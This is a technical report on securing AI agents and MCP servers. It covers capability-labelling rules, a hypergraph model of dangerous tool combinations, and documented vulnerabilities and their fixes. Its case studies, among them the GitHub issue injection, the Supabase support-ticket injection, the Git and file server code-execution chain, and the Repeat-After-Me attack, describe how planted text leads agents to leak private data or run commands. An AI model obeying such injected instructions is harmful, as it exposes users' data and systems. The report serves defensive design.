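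That assumption may be wrong. If customers can type comments into a web form that saves them in the database, the database tool brings in untrusted text as well as private data. Relabelling it adds a fifth dangerous pair, database and send message, and raises the number of dangerous subsets from 18 to 20. The third context is no longer safe, so the company would need to limit the recipients or have a person check each message. The original division into two contexts is still safe because the private context has no way to send data out, and this would be true even if the files contained downloads from strangers.

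Letting the database tool write as well as read causes more trouble under the Rule of Two, because mail, files and the database together then have [A], [B] and [C]. Web fetch, mail and the database would each need a separate context. If the database also contained customers' comments, its tool would have all three properties by itself, and dividing the tools would not help. A read-only account removes [C] and makes the two contexts acceptable again.

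The protection also depends on nothing passing between the contexts. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) counts two agents as linked when one can write to a resource that the other can read. This covers a shared folder or a memory feature that carries notes from one conversation to the next. If the private context could save notes that the web context later read, an email could instruct the model to save the customer list as a note, and a web page could then instruct the model in the web context to send that note out. A user who pastes text from one conversation into the other also creates a link.

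The opposite direction is less dangerous here. The web context could send a message to the user's own mailbox, where the private context would read it. This would give an attacker another way to deliver instructions, but strangers can already write to the mailbox, and the private context would still have no way to send data out.

The designer must also label the host's own features. If the host automatically loads images in the model's answers, the private context can leak data through an image address, even though none of its tools can send anything.

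### Spera's formal version

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) expresses the problem mathematically. In an ordinary capability graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that having the first is enough to obtain the second. Such arrows cannot directly express the conditions for a leak, which requires three properties at once.

Spera therefore uses a directed hypergraph, *H* = (*V*, 𝓕), where *V* is the set of capabilities and 𝓕 is a set of rules called hyperarcs. Each hyperarc (*S*, *T*) means that if everything in *S* is present, everything in *T* becomes available. The office assistant can be described with nine capabilities (five tools, three properties and the leak) and six hyperarcs:

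- {web fetch} → {untrusted, way out}
- {mail} → {untrusted, private}
- {files} → {private}
- {database} → {private}
- {send message} → {way out}
- {untrusted, private, way out} → {leak}

The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that eventually becomes available from it. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The closure algorithm gives each hyperarc a counter for the preconditions it still lacks. For each available capability, it subtracts one from the counter of every hyperarc that needs that capability. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds that hyperarc's results to the capabilities still to process. For the set {mail, send message}, the counter for the leak hyperarc starts at three. Mail supplies untrusted content and private data, which lowers it to one, and the message tool supplies a way to send data out, which lowers it to zero.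 The leak is then in the closure, so the set is unsafe.

The running time is *O*(*n* + *mk*), where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of hyperarcs and *k* the largest number of preconditions in any hyperarc. The time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the description.

Spera's central theorem is that safe sets are not closed under union, so combining two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u₁*, *u₂* and a forbidden *f*, and one hyperarc {*u₁*, *u₂*} → {*f*}. Neither *u₁* nor *u₂* leads to *f* alone, but the two together do. In the office assistant, mail and the message tool are such a pair. If an organisation approves two servers separately, it still doesn't know whether it can safely connect both to the same agent.

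In this model, removing capabilities never makes a safe set unsafe. The minimal unsafe sets therefore describe the whole boundary between safe and unsafe. Once a designer has listed them, they can check a new combination by looking for any of the listed sets inside it.

Under Spera's own definition, checking whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is quick. One closure run shows whether the set is unsafe, and one more run for each member shows whether the set becomes safe without it. Spera therefore overstates the difficulty by claiming that this check is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known.

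Finding all the minimal sets can take a lot of computation because there may be very many of them. If a harmful outcome needs 20 ingredients and each can be supplied by either of its own two tools, the 40 tools form more than a million minimal sets. The trifecta avoids this problem because it has only three ingredients.

Spera also claims to prove that each added capability brings diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. The three-capability example contradicts this. Adding *u₁* to an empty set makes one new capability available, while adding it after *u₂* makes two available, *u₁* and *f*. This error undermines the paper's guarantee about choosing which capabilities to acquire, but not the closure algorithm or the central theorem.

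Spera concedes that the mathematics behind the central theorem was already known in logic programming and in Petri nets, a method for modelling processes, and presents its application to AI agents as the contribution. Security researchers have also studied combined privileges for decades. Spera also says that a provisional patent protects the paper's methods, which gives the author a commercial interest in their adoption. For a system with five tools and three labels, a table works just as well. The hypergraph is more useful when one tool's result enables another over several steps, or when several harmful outcomes result from different combinations.

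The paper also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool tasks contained joint dependencies, meaning that a step needed the results of at least two others. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench, two public collections of agent tasks. These figures do not measure danger, since a harmless task such as booking a trip may need both a price and a visa check. An automated rule identified the dependencies, and Spera has yet to complete a planned replication on two other collections. The result suggests that strict separation would interfere with many legitimate tasks, as it did in Maloyan and Namiot's experiment.

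### Vulnerabilities that need several tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looked for dangerous tool combinations in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them, and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications. The paper attributes 302 of these to combinations of tools and 63 to single tools, although Jiang and colleagues cite all 365 as multi-tool vulnerabilities.

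ChainFuzzer works backwards from risky operations, such as running a command. It first searches the code for sink tools, whose inputs can influence such an operation. It found 199 of them. It then looks for other tools that could supply those inputs, either directly or through something stored, such as a file. One typical chain searches the web for a software fix, downloads it, saves it and runs it, so text written by a stranger can end up running as a program.

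A language model discarded implausible chains, which left 2,388. ChainFuzzer then revised its requests to each agent to try to get the agent to follow the chain five times in a row, and succeeded for 2,213 chains. Finally, it inserted attack text and checked whether the text reached the risky operation. In a manual check of 200 extracted chains, 183 were entirely correct.

Most of the vulnerabilities differ from the data theft that the trifecta describes. They include 121 in which an attacker's text reached a command, 79 in which it reached program code, and 45 in which it reached a database query. Another 97 let an attacker choose an address for the application to contact, possibly inside a private network, and 23 involved templates that the application executes.

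A malicious user triggered 225 of the 365 vulnerabilities, which matters mainly when an application runs on someone else's computer. Outside content triggered the other 140, the situation that most concerns the office assistant. Wu and colleagues do not say how many of those 140 needed several tools, but at least 77 must have, since only 63 of the 365 involved a single tool. Some vulnerabilities must also end in the same tool, because there are only 199 sink tools, so a single repair could remove several. The researchers counted a command injection as successful when the attack text influenced the arguments of the command call, without also requiring the harmful effect they checked for in program code.

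The tests also show why a designer should not rely on the model to refuse: an attack it refuses may succeed in another form. The agents used GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced. On 100 vulnerabilities that the researchers had already confirmed, the original attack text worked in 18.2% of 500 attempts. When ChainFuzzer disguised the text in different ways, 88.6% of attempts worked. These rates do not apply to agents in general, because the sample contained only known vulnerabilities.

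The labelling procedure can cover these vulnerabilities with one more label, for tools that run code or make changes that are hard to undo. The designer treats untrusted content plus that label as a complete set, even when no private data is involved. This also answers Willison's objection to the Rule of Two. In the office assistant, the message tool also gets this label, because nobody can take back a message that a customer has read. Web fetch and the message tool are then a dangerous pair, and they can share a context only if the host restricts the recipients or a person approves each message.

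## Documented vulnerabilities and which boundary failed in each

Reported cases show which boundaries have failed in practice. Most come from security researchers who tested their own accounts or systems, so they prove that an attack was possible, but not that anyone suffered one. Many cases have a CVE number, which identifies a flaw in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10.

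### One server with everything the attack needed

Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that needed only GitHub's official MCP server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, then posted an issue on the public one with instructions for AI agents. They asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions, read the private repositories and published private information in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one. The leak included the account owner's salary, the names of private projects and a plan to move to South America.

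GitHub's access control worked as designed. The server used the owner's token, and the owner was entitled to read the private repositories and write to the public one. The system had no boundary between private and public repositories while the agent was working with both. The researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow" when asked for approval and then stop checking.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. It recommended giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting each session to one repository. Its product enforces such limits, so it had a commercial interest in this conclusion. Invariant is right that the server cannot detect whether a stranger's text prompted a call, but a token that covered only the public repository would also have stopped this leak, without extra software. The one-repository limit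 also blocks legitimate work across projects, and it does not stop an injected instruction from damaging the repository the agent is already using.

A similar case involved Supabase, which provides databases for app developers. The security company General Analysis demonstrated the attack, and *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) explains it. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by the attacker, contains instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent does so, and the attacker reads the reply.

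In this attack, the agent leaks the data by writing it to a database row that the attacker can read, without sending an email or requesting a web page. A designer who labels tools should therefore treat a write tool as a way for data to leave whenever outsiders can see the result.

The agent connected with a database role that was exempt from row-level security, the rules that decide which rows each user can see. Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that MCP does not bypass these rules, but conceded that the server had run with higher privileges in this case. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the rules still applied to ordinary users but not to the agent. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

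Supabase had tried to defend against injected text by adding warnings to query results and using a language model to detect dangerous content. Both measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. The company now advises developers never to connect agents to production data and to keep manual approval switched on. It also offers a read-only mode, which Willison notes would have stopped the attacker from extracting data in this demonstration. This protection fails if another connected tool, such as one that fetches web pages, can send data out.

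### Flaws in database servers

Under MCP, each server's developer decides how the server checks its callers and communicates with the system behind it. Researchers at the internet security company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated, AI-supported tool and reported flaws in three, all of which connect agents to databases.

The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, verified the user's identity and inspected each query before running it. However, it did not check the database name, which it placed in front of the query, and it inspected only the first part of the query. An attacker could therefore put commands in the database name and have Doris run them (CVE-2025-66335). Akamai told Apache in late November 2025, and Apache released a patch on 30 December. The report describes an attacker with access to a connected client, but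 prompt injection might be enough, because the model writes the arguments of each call.

StarTree's server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database, required no login when it ran over HTTP, so anyone who could reach it over the network could use its tools. It accepted any query that began with SELECT. StarTree added OAuth, a standard way to grant access through tokens, two weeks after Akamai contacted it in September 2025. That is probably why the researchers list only versions up to 1.1.0 as affected.

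OAuth was optional, though, and off by default, so an operator who installed version 2 and kept the default settings was still exposed. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and lists every version up to 3.0.1 as affected. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), version 3.1.0 fixed the flaw on 25 May 2026. It accepts only local connections by default and refuses wider access unless OAuth is on.

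One component of Alibaba's server for RDS, its managed database service, returned descriptions of stored tables to anyone who could reach it (CVE-2026-9680). These descriptions can reveal table names and structure. Alibaba decided in November 2025 not to fix the flaw, which it classified as "not applicable", so operators have to restrict access to the component themselves.

None of the three flaws is specific to language models. Web developers have long known how to prevent SQL injection and require logins, but the developer of each new server can make the same mistakes again.

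### A Git server combined with a file server

Git is a program that records successive versions of files. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in the reference server that Anthropic maintained for it:

- **CVE-2025-68145:** the operator could restrict the server to one repository, but the server never compared the path in a call with that setting.
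- **CVE-2025-68143:** a tool could turn any directory the server could access into a repository, which let the other Git tools read the files in it.
- **CVE-2025-68144:** the server passed one argument to Git without checking it, so a caller could make Git overwrite a file.

An attacker could use these flaws through prompt injection, for example by putting instructions in a project's README file. Together with Anthropic's Filesystem server, they also allowed the attacker to run code on the user's machine:

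1. The Git server turns a directory into a repository.
2. The file server writes a setting there that makes Git run a command whenever it prepares certain files for saving.
3. The Git server prepares one of those files, and Git runs the attacker's command.

The file server only had to do its normal job of writing files, which a code editor's built-in file writing could do instead. Cyata says the flaws worked "on any configuration out of the box". This applies to reading and overwriting files, but running code also required a tool that could write files.

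The two servers ran as separate processes, but this offered no protection because they shared a directory. One wrote a file there, and the other caused Git to act on it.

The labelling procedure could easily miss this chain, since a tool that prepares a file for saving doesn't look like a tool that runs code. Cyata advises organisations to check which servers they run together. To find such a chain, a reviewer also has to know what the underlying program does with the files it reads.

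Cyata first reported the missing path checks to Anthropic on 24 June 2025, and the report was closed a day later as informative. In July, Cyata sent a second report that showed code execution. Anthropic accepted it in September and published the three CVEs in December.

The sources disagree about which version is safe. GCVE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) says that version 2025.9.25 removed the tool for creating repositories. For the overwriting flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) names version 2025.12.17, but Cyata recommends 2025.12.18. The Hacker News (2026) also gives 2025.12.18 for the missing path check. An operator should therefore use 2025.12.18 or later.

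GCVE lists the repository-creation flaw with a severity score of 6.5 (medium) under version 4.0 of the scoring system and 8.8 (high) under version 3.1. Both scores rate one flaw in one product, so a company that looks up each of its servers separately will not find a score for the servers in combination.

### Calls that the host handled wrongly

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found a flaw that appears only when an agent has several servers. They connected two servers to Cursor, each with a tool named `send_email`. Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name so the model could tell the two apart. But when Cursor sent the call, it ignored the server's name and used whichever tool came first in its list. In a logged test, the model chose one server's tool and Cursor called the other's.

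A hostile server listed first could receive messages meant for a trusted one, even when the model chose correctly. Tests of four hosts found this flaw only in Cursor. Its developers acknowledged the behaviour but classified it as a functional issue, not a security one.

Hosts can also mistake ordinary text for a tool call. Divya (2026), in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools in MCP*, reports on ToFu, an October 2026 study by researchers at three universities. In their "Repeat-After-Me" attack, the attacker supplies text that names a tool and its arguments, and asks the model to repeat it. If the repeated text matches the format for a tool call, the host runs it, even if the model never decided that the call was useful. The attack worked in six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI.

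### Separation between customers at Asana

Asana, which makes project-management software, took its MCP server offline in June 2025 after finding a bug that could have exposed one organisation's data to users from another.

The customers could do little to prevent this. A host has access only to its own valid request and the server's reply, and cannot reliably determine which organisation's data the reply contains. Only the server's operator can enforce this boundary, by checking the caller's organisation on every request or by storing each customer's data separately.

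### A trusted package that turned hostile

The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a new version secretly sent a copy of every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked as expected.

This attack needed no prompt injection, because the package already received every message in normal use. Asking the user to approve each call would not have exposed it either. The package added the extra address after the host had delivered the call, so the user would have seen the correct recipient and text.

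In that case the package's own developer made the change. An outsider can also take over someone else's server, and Li and Gao looked for opportunities to do so in public registries, the directories where users find MCP servers. They collected their data in June and July 2025 and found several routes:

- **Leaked tokens.** Developers had posted 5,659 example configurations on one registry, mcp.so. Nine contained a GitHub token, and five of those tokens still worked. An attacker could use one to change the developer's code.
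- **Deleted accounts.** GitHub lets anyone register a deleted account's name after 90 days. The researchers found 212 registry entries that pointed to such accounts, so an attacker could recreate the missing server under its old address.
- **Renamed accounts.** GitHub redirects visitors from an old account name to the new one until someone else registers the old name. Another 304 entries depended on such a redirect.
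- **Similar names.** On npm, a large public collection of JavaScript packages, 408 groups of MCP packages differed only in an added part such as `-mcp` or `-mcp-server`. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers.

These figures count opportunities, and the researchers did not report that anyone had used them. Most of the similar names probably come from developers who independently built servers for the same service. A takeover would be more damaging because a common way to start a local server downloads the newest version from npm every time, so users could receive a hostile change without doing anything.

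### The commands that start local servers

The host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, OX Security called this mechanism a critical, systemic vulnerability in MCP. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*, OX objected that Anthropic's software development kits run whatever command they receive, even one that doesn't start an MCP server. In that case the host gets an error, but only after the command has run.

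ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes how researchers found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. Users could add their own local MCP server by entering a command and its arguments, and any command they entered ran on the machine hosting the application. The researchers traced this behaviour through a library from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, to Anthropic's own code. Both companies replied that the behaviour was expected.

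Anthropic added that it did not consider the reported issue a valid vulnerability because "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later revised its security policy to advise caution with local servers, and said developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX answered that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find and fix a danger built into the official development kits.

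Who is right depends on who can supply the command. If someone edits the configuration on their own laptop, no boundary fails, because they could run the same command without MCP. Anthropic's reply fits this case, but not a web application that accepts the command from a visitor. The visitor has no right to run programs on the application's machine, and the machine's owner never sees a request for permission. In that case the application's developer opened the boundary, probably without realising that the form for adding a server also let visitors run any program.

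The software kits could make this mistake less likely, for example by accepting only commands the developer has listed in advance. The developer has to write that list because the feature is meant to start programs, and the kits have no way to tell which ones are safe. Allowing only well-known launchers would not help much, since some of them can download and run any public package.

OX's evidence varies in strength. Its researchers say they ran commands on six live services with paying customers, which would show that real products had the flaw. They also reported more than 30 cases to developers, which led to at least ten CVEs rated high or critical. The larger figures in Infosecurity Magazine, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are OX's own estimates of exposure. A download counts even if the application never lets an outsider choose a command.

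### What the population studies counted

Individual cases don't show how common such flaws are. Four studies examined larger sets of servers, and their results differ widely.

| Study | Servers examined | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao, mid-2025 | About 31,000 registry entries | Searched the code for dangerous patterns | 833 entries with a likely flaw (2.7%) |
| Akamai, 2025 | About 300 official servers | Automated review with AI support | Flaws reported in 3 |
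| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 servers open to the internet | Sent test requests to live servers | 68 vulnerabilities |
| ToFu, October 2026 | 273 open-source servers | Ran the tools with hostile inputs | 253 vulnerabilities in 118 servers (43%) |

Li and Gao found 833 vulnerable servers among about 31,058 entries from which they could extract tools, a share of 2.7%. This share is approximate because several entries can point to the same code. Dividing by all 67,057 entries they collected would give 1.2%, but those entries came from six registries and the code search covered only four.

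The search flagged a server when a tool's argument could reach a risky operation, such as running code. The researchers checked 41 of the 377 flagged servers from mcp.so by hand and confirmed 37 by reading the code, without carrying out an attack. They did not measure how many vulnerable servers the search missed, and the search could not find tools that a program adds while running.

The same study found only 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, and most of these were demonstrations of the problem. This suggests that openly malicious descriptions were rare in public registries in mid-2025. However, the search relied on specific phrases and attention-grabbing labels, so it would have missed malicious descriptions worded differently.

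In *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Padilla (2026) tested live servers instead of reading code. He gathered addresses from eleven sources during July 2026 and confirmed 640 MCP servers. He ran a full set of tests on 414 of them and checked the serious findings himself, which left 68 vulnerabilities, 19 of them public when he wrote the paper.

In one published case, a server fetched any web address a caller gave it, including an internal address where cloud machines can obtain credentials. The request to that address took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison request. Padilla concludes that the credentials were accessible. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a connection that timed out could take just as long, and he did not retrieve any data, for ethical reasons.

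Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, though some of these used fixed tokens or keys. In the one scan that counted unprotected servers, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. Padilla says he tested only servers that were open to the public without authentication. Servers that rejected his first requests dropped out of the sample, which raises the share without OAuth. The 91.8% figure therefore cannot be generalized to all remote MCP servers, let alone local ones.

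Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands without requiring a login. He identified them by their names and descriptions and sent at most harmless test commands, so some may run in a restricted environment where an attacker would gain little. Anyone on the internet could take over the machine behind any tool that runs commands without such restrictions.

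Of the 464 servers that he confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were offline three days later. Attackers have less time to find a short-lived server, but its developer may also never receive a warning about it.

The ToFu researchers used the broadest definition of a flaw. According to Divya, they compared each tool's behaviour with its documentation. For example, if the documentation said a tool could read only one folder, they tested whether it would read a file outside that folder. This helps explain why they found problems in 43% of servers, while the code search found them in 2.7%. The samples also differed, so the figures do not show that servers became less secure between 2025 and 2026.

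None of the four studies measured exploitation or examined server logs for past attacks, so they cannot rule out that attacks occurred. A flaw in published code does no harm if no one runs the server, and may do little if the server holds no valuable data. To exploit many of the flaws, an attacker must also get text into the agent's context, and the model must write the harmful call. Li and Gao and the ToFu researchers showed in separate experiments that an attacker can get models to write such calls, but the counts do not measure how often this would work for the flaws in the table.

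Some public records include known attacks on individual flaws. GCVE shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation of the Git server's repository-creation flaw on 18 December 2025, the day after the flaw was published. In October 2026, a statistical forecast on the same page put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 8%, higher than for roughly 95% of catalogued vulnerabilities.

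### What separate servers would have changed

For each case, the table shows what would have changed if every tool had its own server and credentials but the host still placed everything in one context. It compares this with a measure that would have addressed the failure directly.

| Failure | Effect of the split | More direct protection |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub leak | None | A token for one repository |
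| Supabase leak | None | Read-only access and no other way out |
| Doris injection | Little | A database account with few rights |
| Open Pinot and Alibaba servers | Partly contained | A required login |
| Git and file servers | None, as they were already separate | Working path checks and separate disks |
| Cursor's misdirected calls | Worse | Calls matched to the server the model chose |
| Asana's customer data | Little | Separate storage for each customer |
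| postmark-mcp | Partly contained | A fixed, reviewed version |
| Commands that start servers | Worse | A list of servers that outsiders cannot change |

Using one server to read issues and another to read private files would not have stopped the GitHub attack, because the model would still have carried the data from one to the other. For the same reason, the Supabase attack would also have worked with separate servers for reading and writing.

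Splitting tools across servers helps most when the attacker gets in through the server itself, because it limits what the attacker can reach. A stranger who found one server that required no login, like the Pinot server, could use only the tools on that server. A malicious mail package in its own restricted process can still copy every message it sends, but it cannot read the customer database's password. But with the Doris flaw, the injected commands run in the database, so the database account's permissions limit the damage, whichever server holds the tool.

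Splitting tools across several servers makes some failures more likely because it adds parts that can fail. Cursor could confuse two tools only because they came from different servers. Each additional local server needs a command to start it, and each remote server needs its own login check. Servers from outside publishers also add accounts that an attacker could take over. A company that writes all its own servers still has to secure each one.

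## Choosing between one server, several servers and a gateway

Splitting tools across servers contains some failures but has no effect on others, so the best layout depends on which failures a company most needs to contain. It also depends on whom the company is willing to trust, where it will store its passwords and tokens, and how much upkeep it can handle. The table compares six layouts, which a company can combine.

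| Layout | What fails together | Whom the company must trust | Where credentials sit | Cost in work and usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server with all tools | Everything | One developer and one operator | In one process | Lowest; one update and one log |
| One server per service | One service, or everything if the servers share a context | Every server's developer and operator | One set per server | Updates, logins and logs for each server |
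| Servers grouped by trust, or by reading and writing | One group, or everything if the groups share a context | Every developer, but fewer in each group | One set per group | Someone has to sort the tools and keep them sorted |
| Gateway before many servers | Everything the gateway can reach | The gateway's developer and operator, plus those of the servers | Mostly in the gateway | One connection for users, one more critical system for operators |
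| Code sandbox | Everything the model's programs can call | The sandbox's developer, plus those of the servers | In the host or gateway, outside the sandbox | Less text for the model to read, but generated code to run and debug |
| Separate agents | One agent's tools, unless the agents exchange text or files | The host that keeps the agents apart, plus each agent's servers | One set per agent | Some tasks need a handover |

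### One server, one per service, or a few groups

A single server suits a small team that writes all its own tools, but it puts the code that handles strangers' emails in the same process as the customer database password. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends giving each tool one clearly defined purpose, such as running a prepared query instead of arbitrary SQL commands. This limits what the model can request, whichever layout is used, but it doesn't help once an attacker controls the process.

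Running one server per service lets each process hold only the credentials for its own service, but careless storage can undo that separation. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (Trail of Bits, 2025) warns that backup tools may copy servers' configuration files, including any tokens in them, to cloud storage.

As a compromise, a company can group its own tools in one server and run each outside developer's tools separately, so that a malicious update to an outside tool cannot read the company's passwords. It can also split tools between a read server, whose account cannot change anything, and a write server with a more powerful account. An attacker who takes over the read server then cannot alter records. The host can also leave the write server disconnected in conversations that only require reading data, but this protection is lost if it always connects both servers.

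The extra work depends on what the company already has. Christian Schneider, a security consultant, estimates that a team already using Docker needs a few days to put its MCP servers in containers with network restrictions. Building OAuth logins from scratch typically takes a few weeks. A team can reuse much of this work for later servers, but it still has to update and monitor each one.

### Expected loss in a year

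Suppose the company has five services, each worth 1 unit, and an attacker has a 2% chance per year of compromising any given server. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability.

- **One server holding all five services:** 0.02 × 5 = 0.10 units.
- **Five contained servers:** 5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.10 units.
- **Five servers sharing a context:** the chance that an attacker compromises at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If any compromise reaches everything, the expected loss is 0.096 × 5, or about 0.48 units.

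"Contained" means an attacker who takes over one server cannot reach the others, either directly or through the model. Running the servers as separate processes is not enough to ensure this.

The single server and the contained servers have the same average loss, but the single server's losses are rarer and larger. It has a 2% chance of losing all five services in a year, while the contained servers have a 9.6% chance of losing something, usually one service. A company that could not survive losing all five at once should prefer containment. If every breach leads to the same expensive investigation, the single server looks better because it is breached less often.

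The shared-context split matches the single server only if the single server's risk is about 9.6%. It could easily be that high, because a server with five tools has the flaws of all five. If each separate server's 2% risk comes entirely from its tool's code, merging the tools gives the single server a risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the 2% comes only from running a server, such as from a badly configured login, the merged server's risk stays at 2%. The middle row of the next table assumes 1% from each source.

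| Where the 2% risk comes from | One server | Five contained servers | Five servers sharing a context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a server | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Half from each | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| The tools' code | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

Under these assumptions, several servers can be better than one only if the company contains them, in which case they are never worse. The company should therefore decide whether it can contain the servers before deciding how many to run.

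The results rest on three assumptions.

The calculation assumes that servers are compromised independently. If one event can compromise several servers while each server's risk stays at 2%, the average loss for contained servers stays at 0.10, but the chance of losing all five in a year can rise from about three in a billion to 2%. In a shared context, the average loss falls towards 0.10, because several compromises at once do no more harm than one.

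Separate servers can be compromised together if they share a hosting account. In June 2025, the security company GitGuardian found a flaw at Smithery, a registry that also hosted MCP servers for their developers. Smithery built each server from a folder named in the developer's configuration, but didn't check that the folder belonged to that developer. The researchers named the folder above their own and obtained a token from it. The token was meant for storing finished servers, but it also let them run commands on any machine in Smithery's account. The account held 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. On one, the researchers recorded incoming traffic that contained a client's key for a search service. Smithery deployed a complete fix two days after GitGuardian reported the flaw, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

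A shared cause like this usually adds to the servers' own risks. If a hosting platform has a 1% yearly chance of exposing all five servers, the expected number lost per year rises from 0.10 to 0.15, even if the servers are otherwise contained. Shared code can have a similar effect, which is why OX Security objected to how the official development kits start programs, as ITPro reported.

Suppose the risks are unequal, with one of the five servers at 10% and the others still at 2%. The expected loss rises to 0.18 with containment and to 0.85 in a shared context, where a weak server endangers every service rather than only its own.

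Risks probably differ between servers, since each server's developer makes separate security decisions. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that between 3.1% and 8.6% of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories contain an exploitable flaw. The 2% remains an illustration, because this estimate is not a yearly rate of compromise.

The expected loss of 0.48 assumes that a compromised server reaches all the other services. In a shared context, a hostile server has to get the model to cooperate, which may fail. If it reaches each of the other services only half the time, the expected loss falls to 0.29, or by about 0.04 for every ten-percentage-point drop in reach. The single server's figure also assumes full reach, although some flaws expose only one tool.

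The calculation also leaves out attacks that need no compromised server, such as the GitHub leak. These attacks add about the same risk with one server as with five in one context.

### The case for a gateway

A gateway sits between the host and the servers. The host connects to one address, and the gateway forwards each call to the right server. A company whose employees use several hosts can set its rules once in the gateway instead of repeating them in each host.

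*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a typical product, an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira. The gateway keeps credentials out of the agents' configuration files and checks every tool call against a profile. An employee's laptop then doesn't need the database token, and the employer can withdraw access in one place when someone leaves. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using gateways to collect logs centrally, so that individual components don't need their own logging.

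The protocol's July 2026 revision made gateways easier to build because they can now route calls using the request headers. According to the Model Context Protocol, removing sessions also lets any copy of a server answer any request without shared storage. An operator can run several identical gateways, so the service keeps working if one crashes.

A gateway can tell from the header that a call uses the message tool, but the recipient is in the body, so it has to read the body to enforce a rule about recipients. Some component also has to check that the header and the body name the same tool. Otherwise a caller could put a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body.

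A gateway also covers only the traffic that passes through it. It doesn't automatically cover calls to a local file server on an employee's laptop, and it has no record of the user's original request unless the host includes that request in what it sends.

### The case against a gateway

Christian Schneider calls the gateway a high-value target because an attacker who takes it over gains access to every server behind it. He advises giving the gateway a separate, limited credential for each server instead of one powerful token. This limits the damage from one stolen credential, but an attacker who controls the gateway can still use all of them.

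A gateway can also become a confused deputy without anyone breaking into it. In Schneider's example, a company's proxy connects AI assistants to the personnel system and uses the same identity for all employees. Alice agrees to let it look up her pay. Bob then sends a request through the proxy, which applies Alice's consent and shows him her salary. To prevent this, the gateway must record who gave each consent and check that record on every request.

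In the earlier calculation, adding a gateway with its own 2% risk and access to all five services raises the expected loss of contained servers from 0.10 to about 0.20. If the servers share a context, a gateway that only forwards calls and blocks nothing raises the loss from 0.48 to 0.57. To bring the loss back to 0.48, the gateway's rules must stop about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise spread between servers, which seems achievable if the rules are strict.

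Attackers have already compromised gateway software. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that mainly passes requests to language models but can also connect MCP servers. On 24 March 2026, someone published two versions of its Python package that stole credentials and opened a back door. OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems* (2026) attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. According to SOCRadar, a security company, the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers trusted. The package registry removed both versions within the hour. SOCRadar says more than 2,500 organisations were exposed, though not all of them necessarily lost credentials. People who used LiteLLM's official container image or its cloud service were unaffected.

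A separate flaw let outsiders take over a LiteLLM gateway. Two of its functions let a user test an MCP server before saving it, and they accepted a command that the gateway then ran. OSV's *LiteLLM* explains that anyone with a valid key could use these functions, whatever their role. Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) showed that a second flaw, in the Starlette web framework, removed the need for a key. Anyone who could reach the gateway over the network could then run commands on it, take the stored keys and move on to the connected systems. LiteLLM released a fix on 8 May, more than three weeks before Horizon3.ai confirmed the combined attack, so operators who updated promptly were protected.

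Researchers and developers also reported flaws in three other gateways in 2026:

- **Bifrost** let callers run commands without credentials if its operator had switched off the login for management functions, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026). Version 2.1.0 of the affected component fixes this.
- **ContextForge**, from IBM, let a user with developer rights run a small data-filtering program inside the gateway's own process. IBM says the program could read cryptographic keys and database passwords, which were enough to forge an administrator's token.
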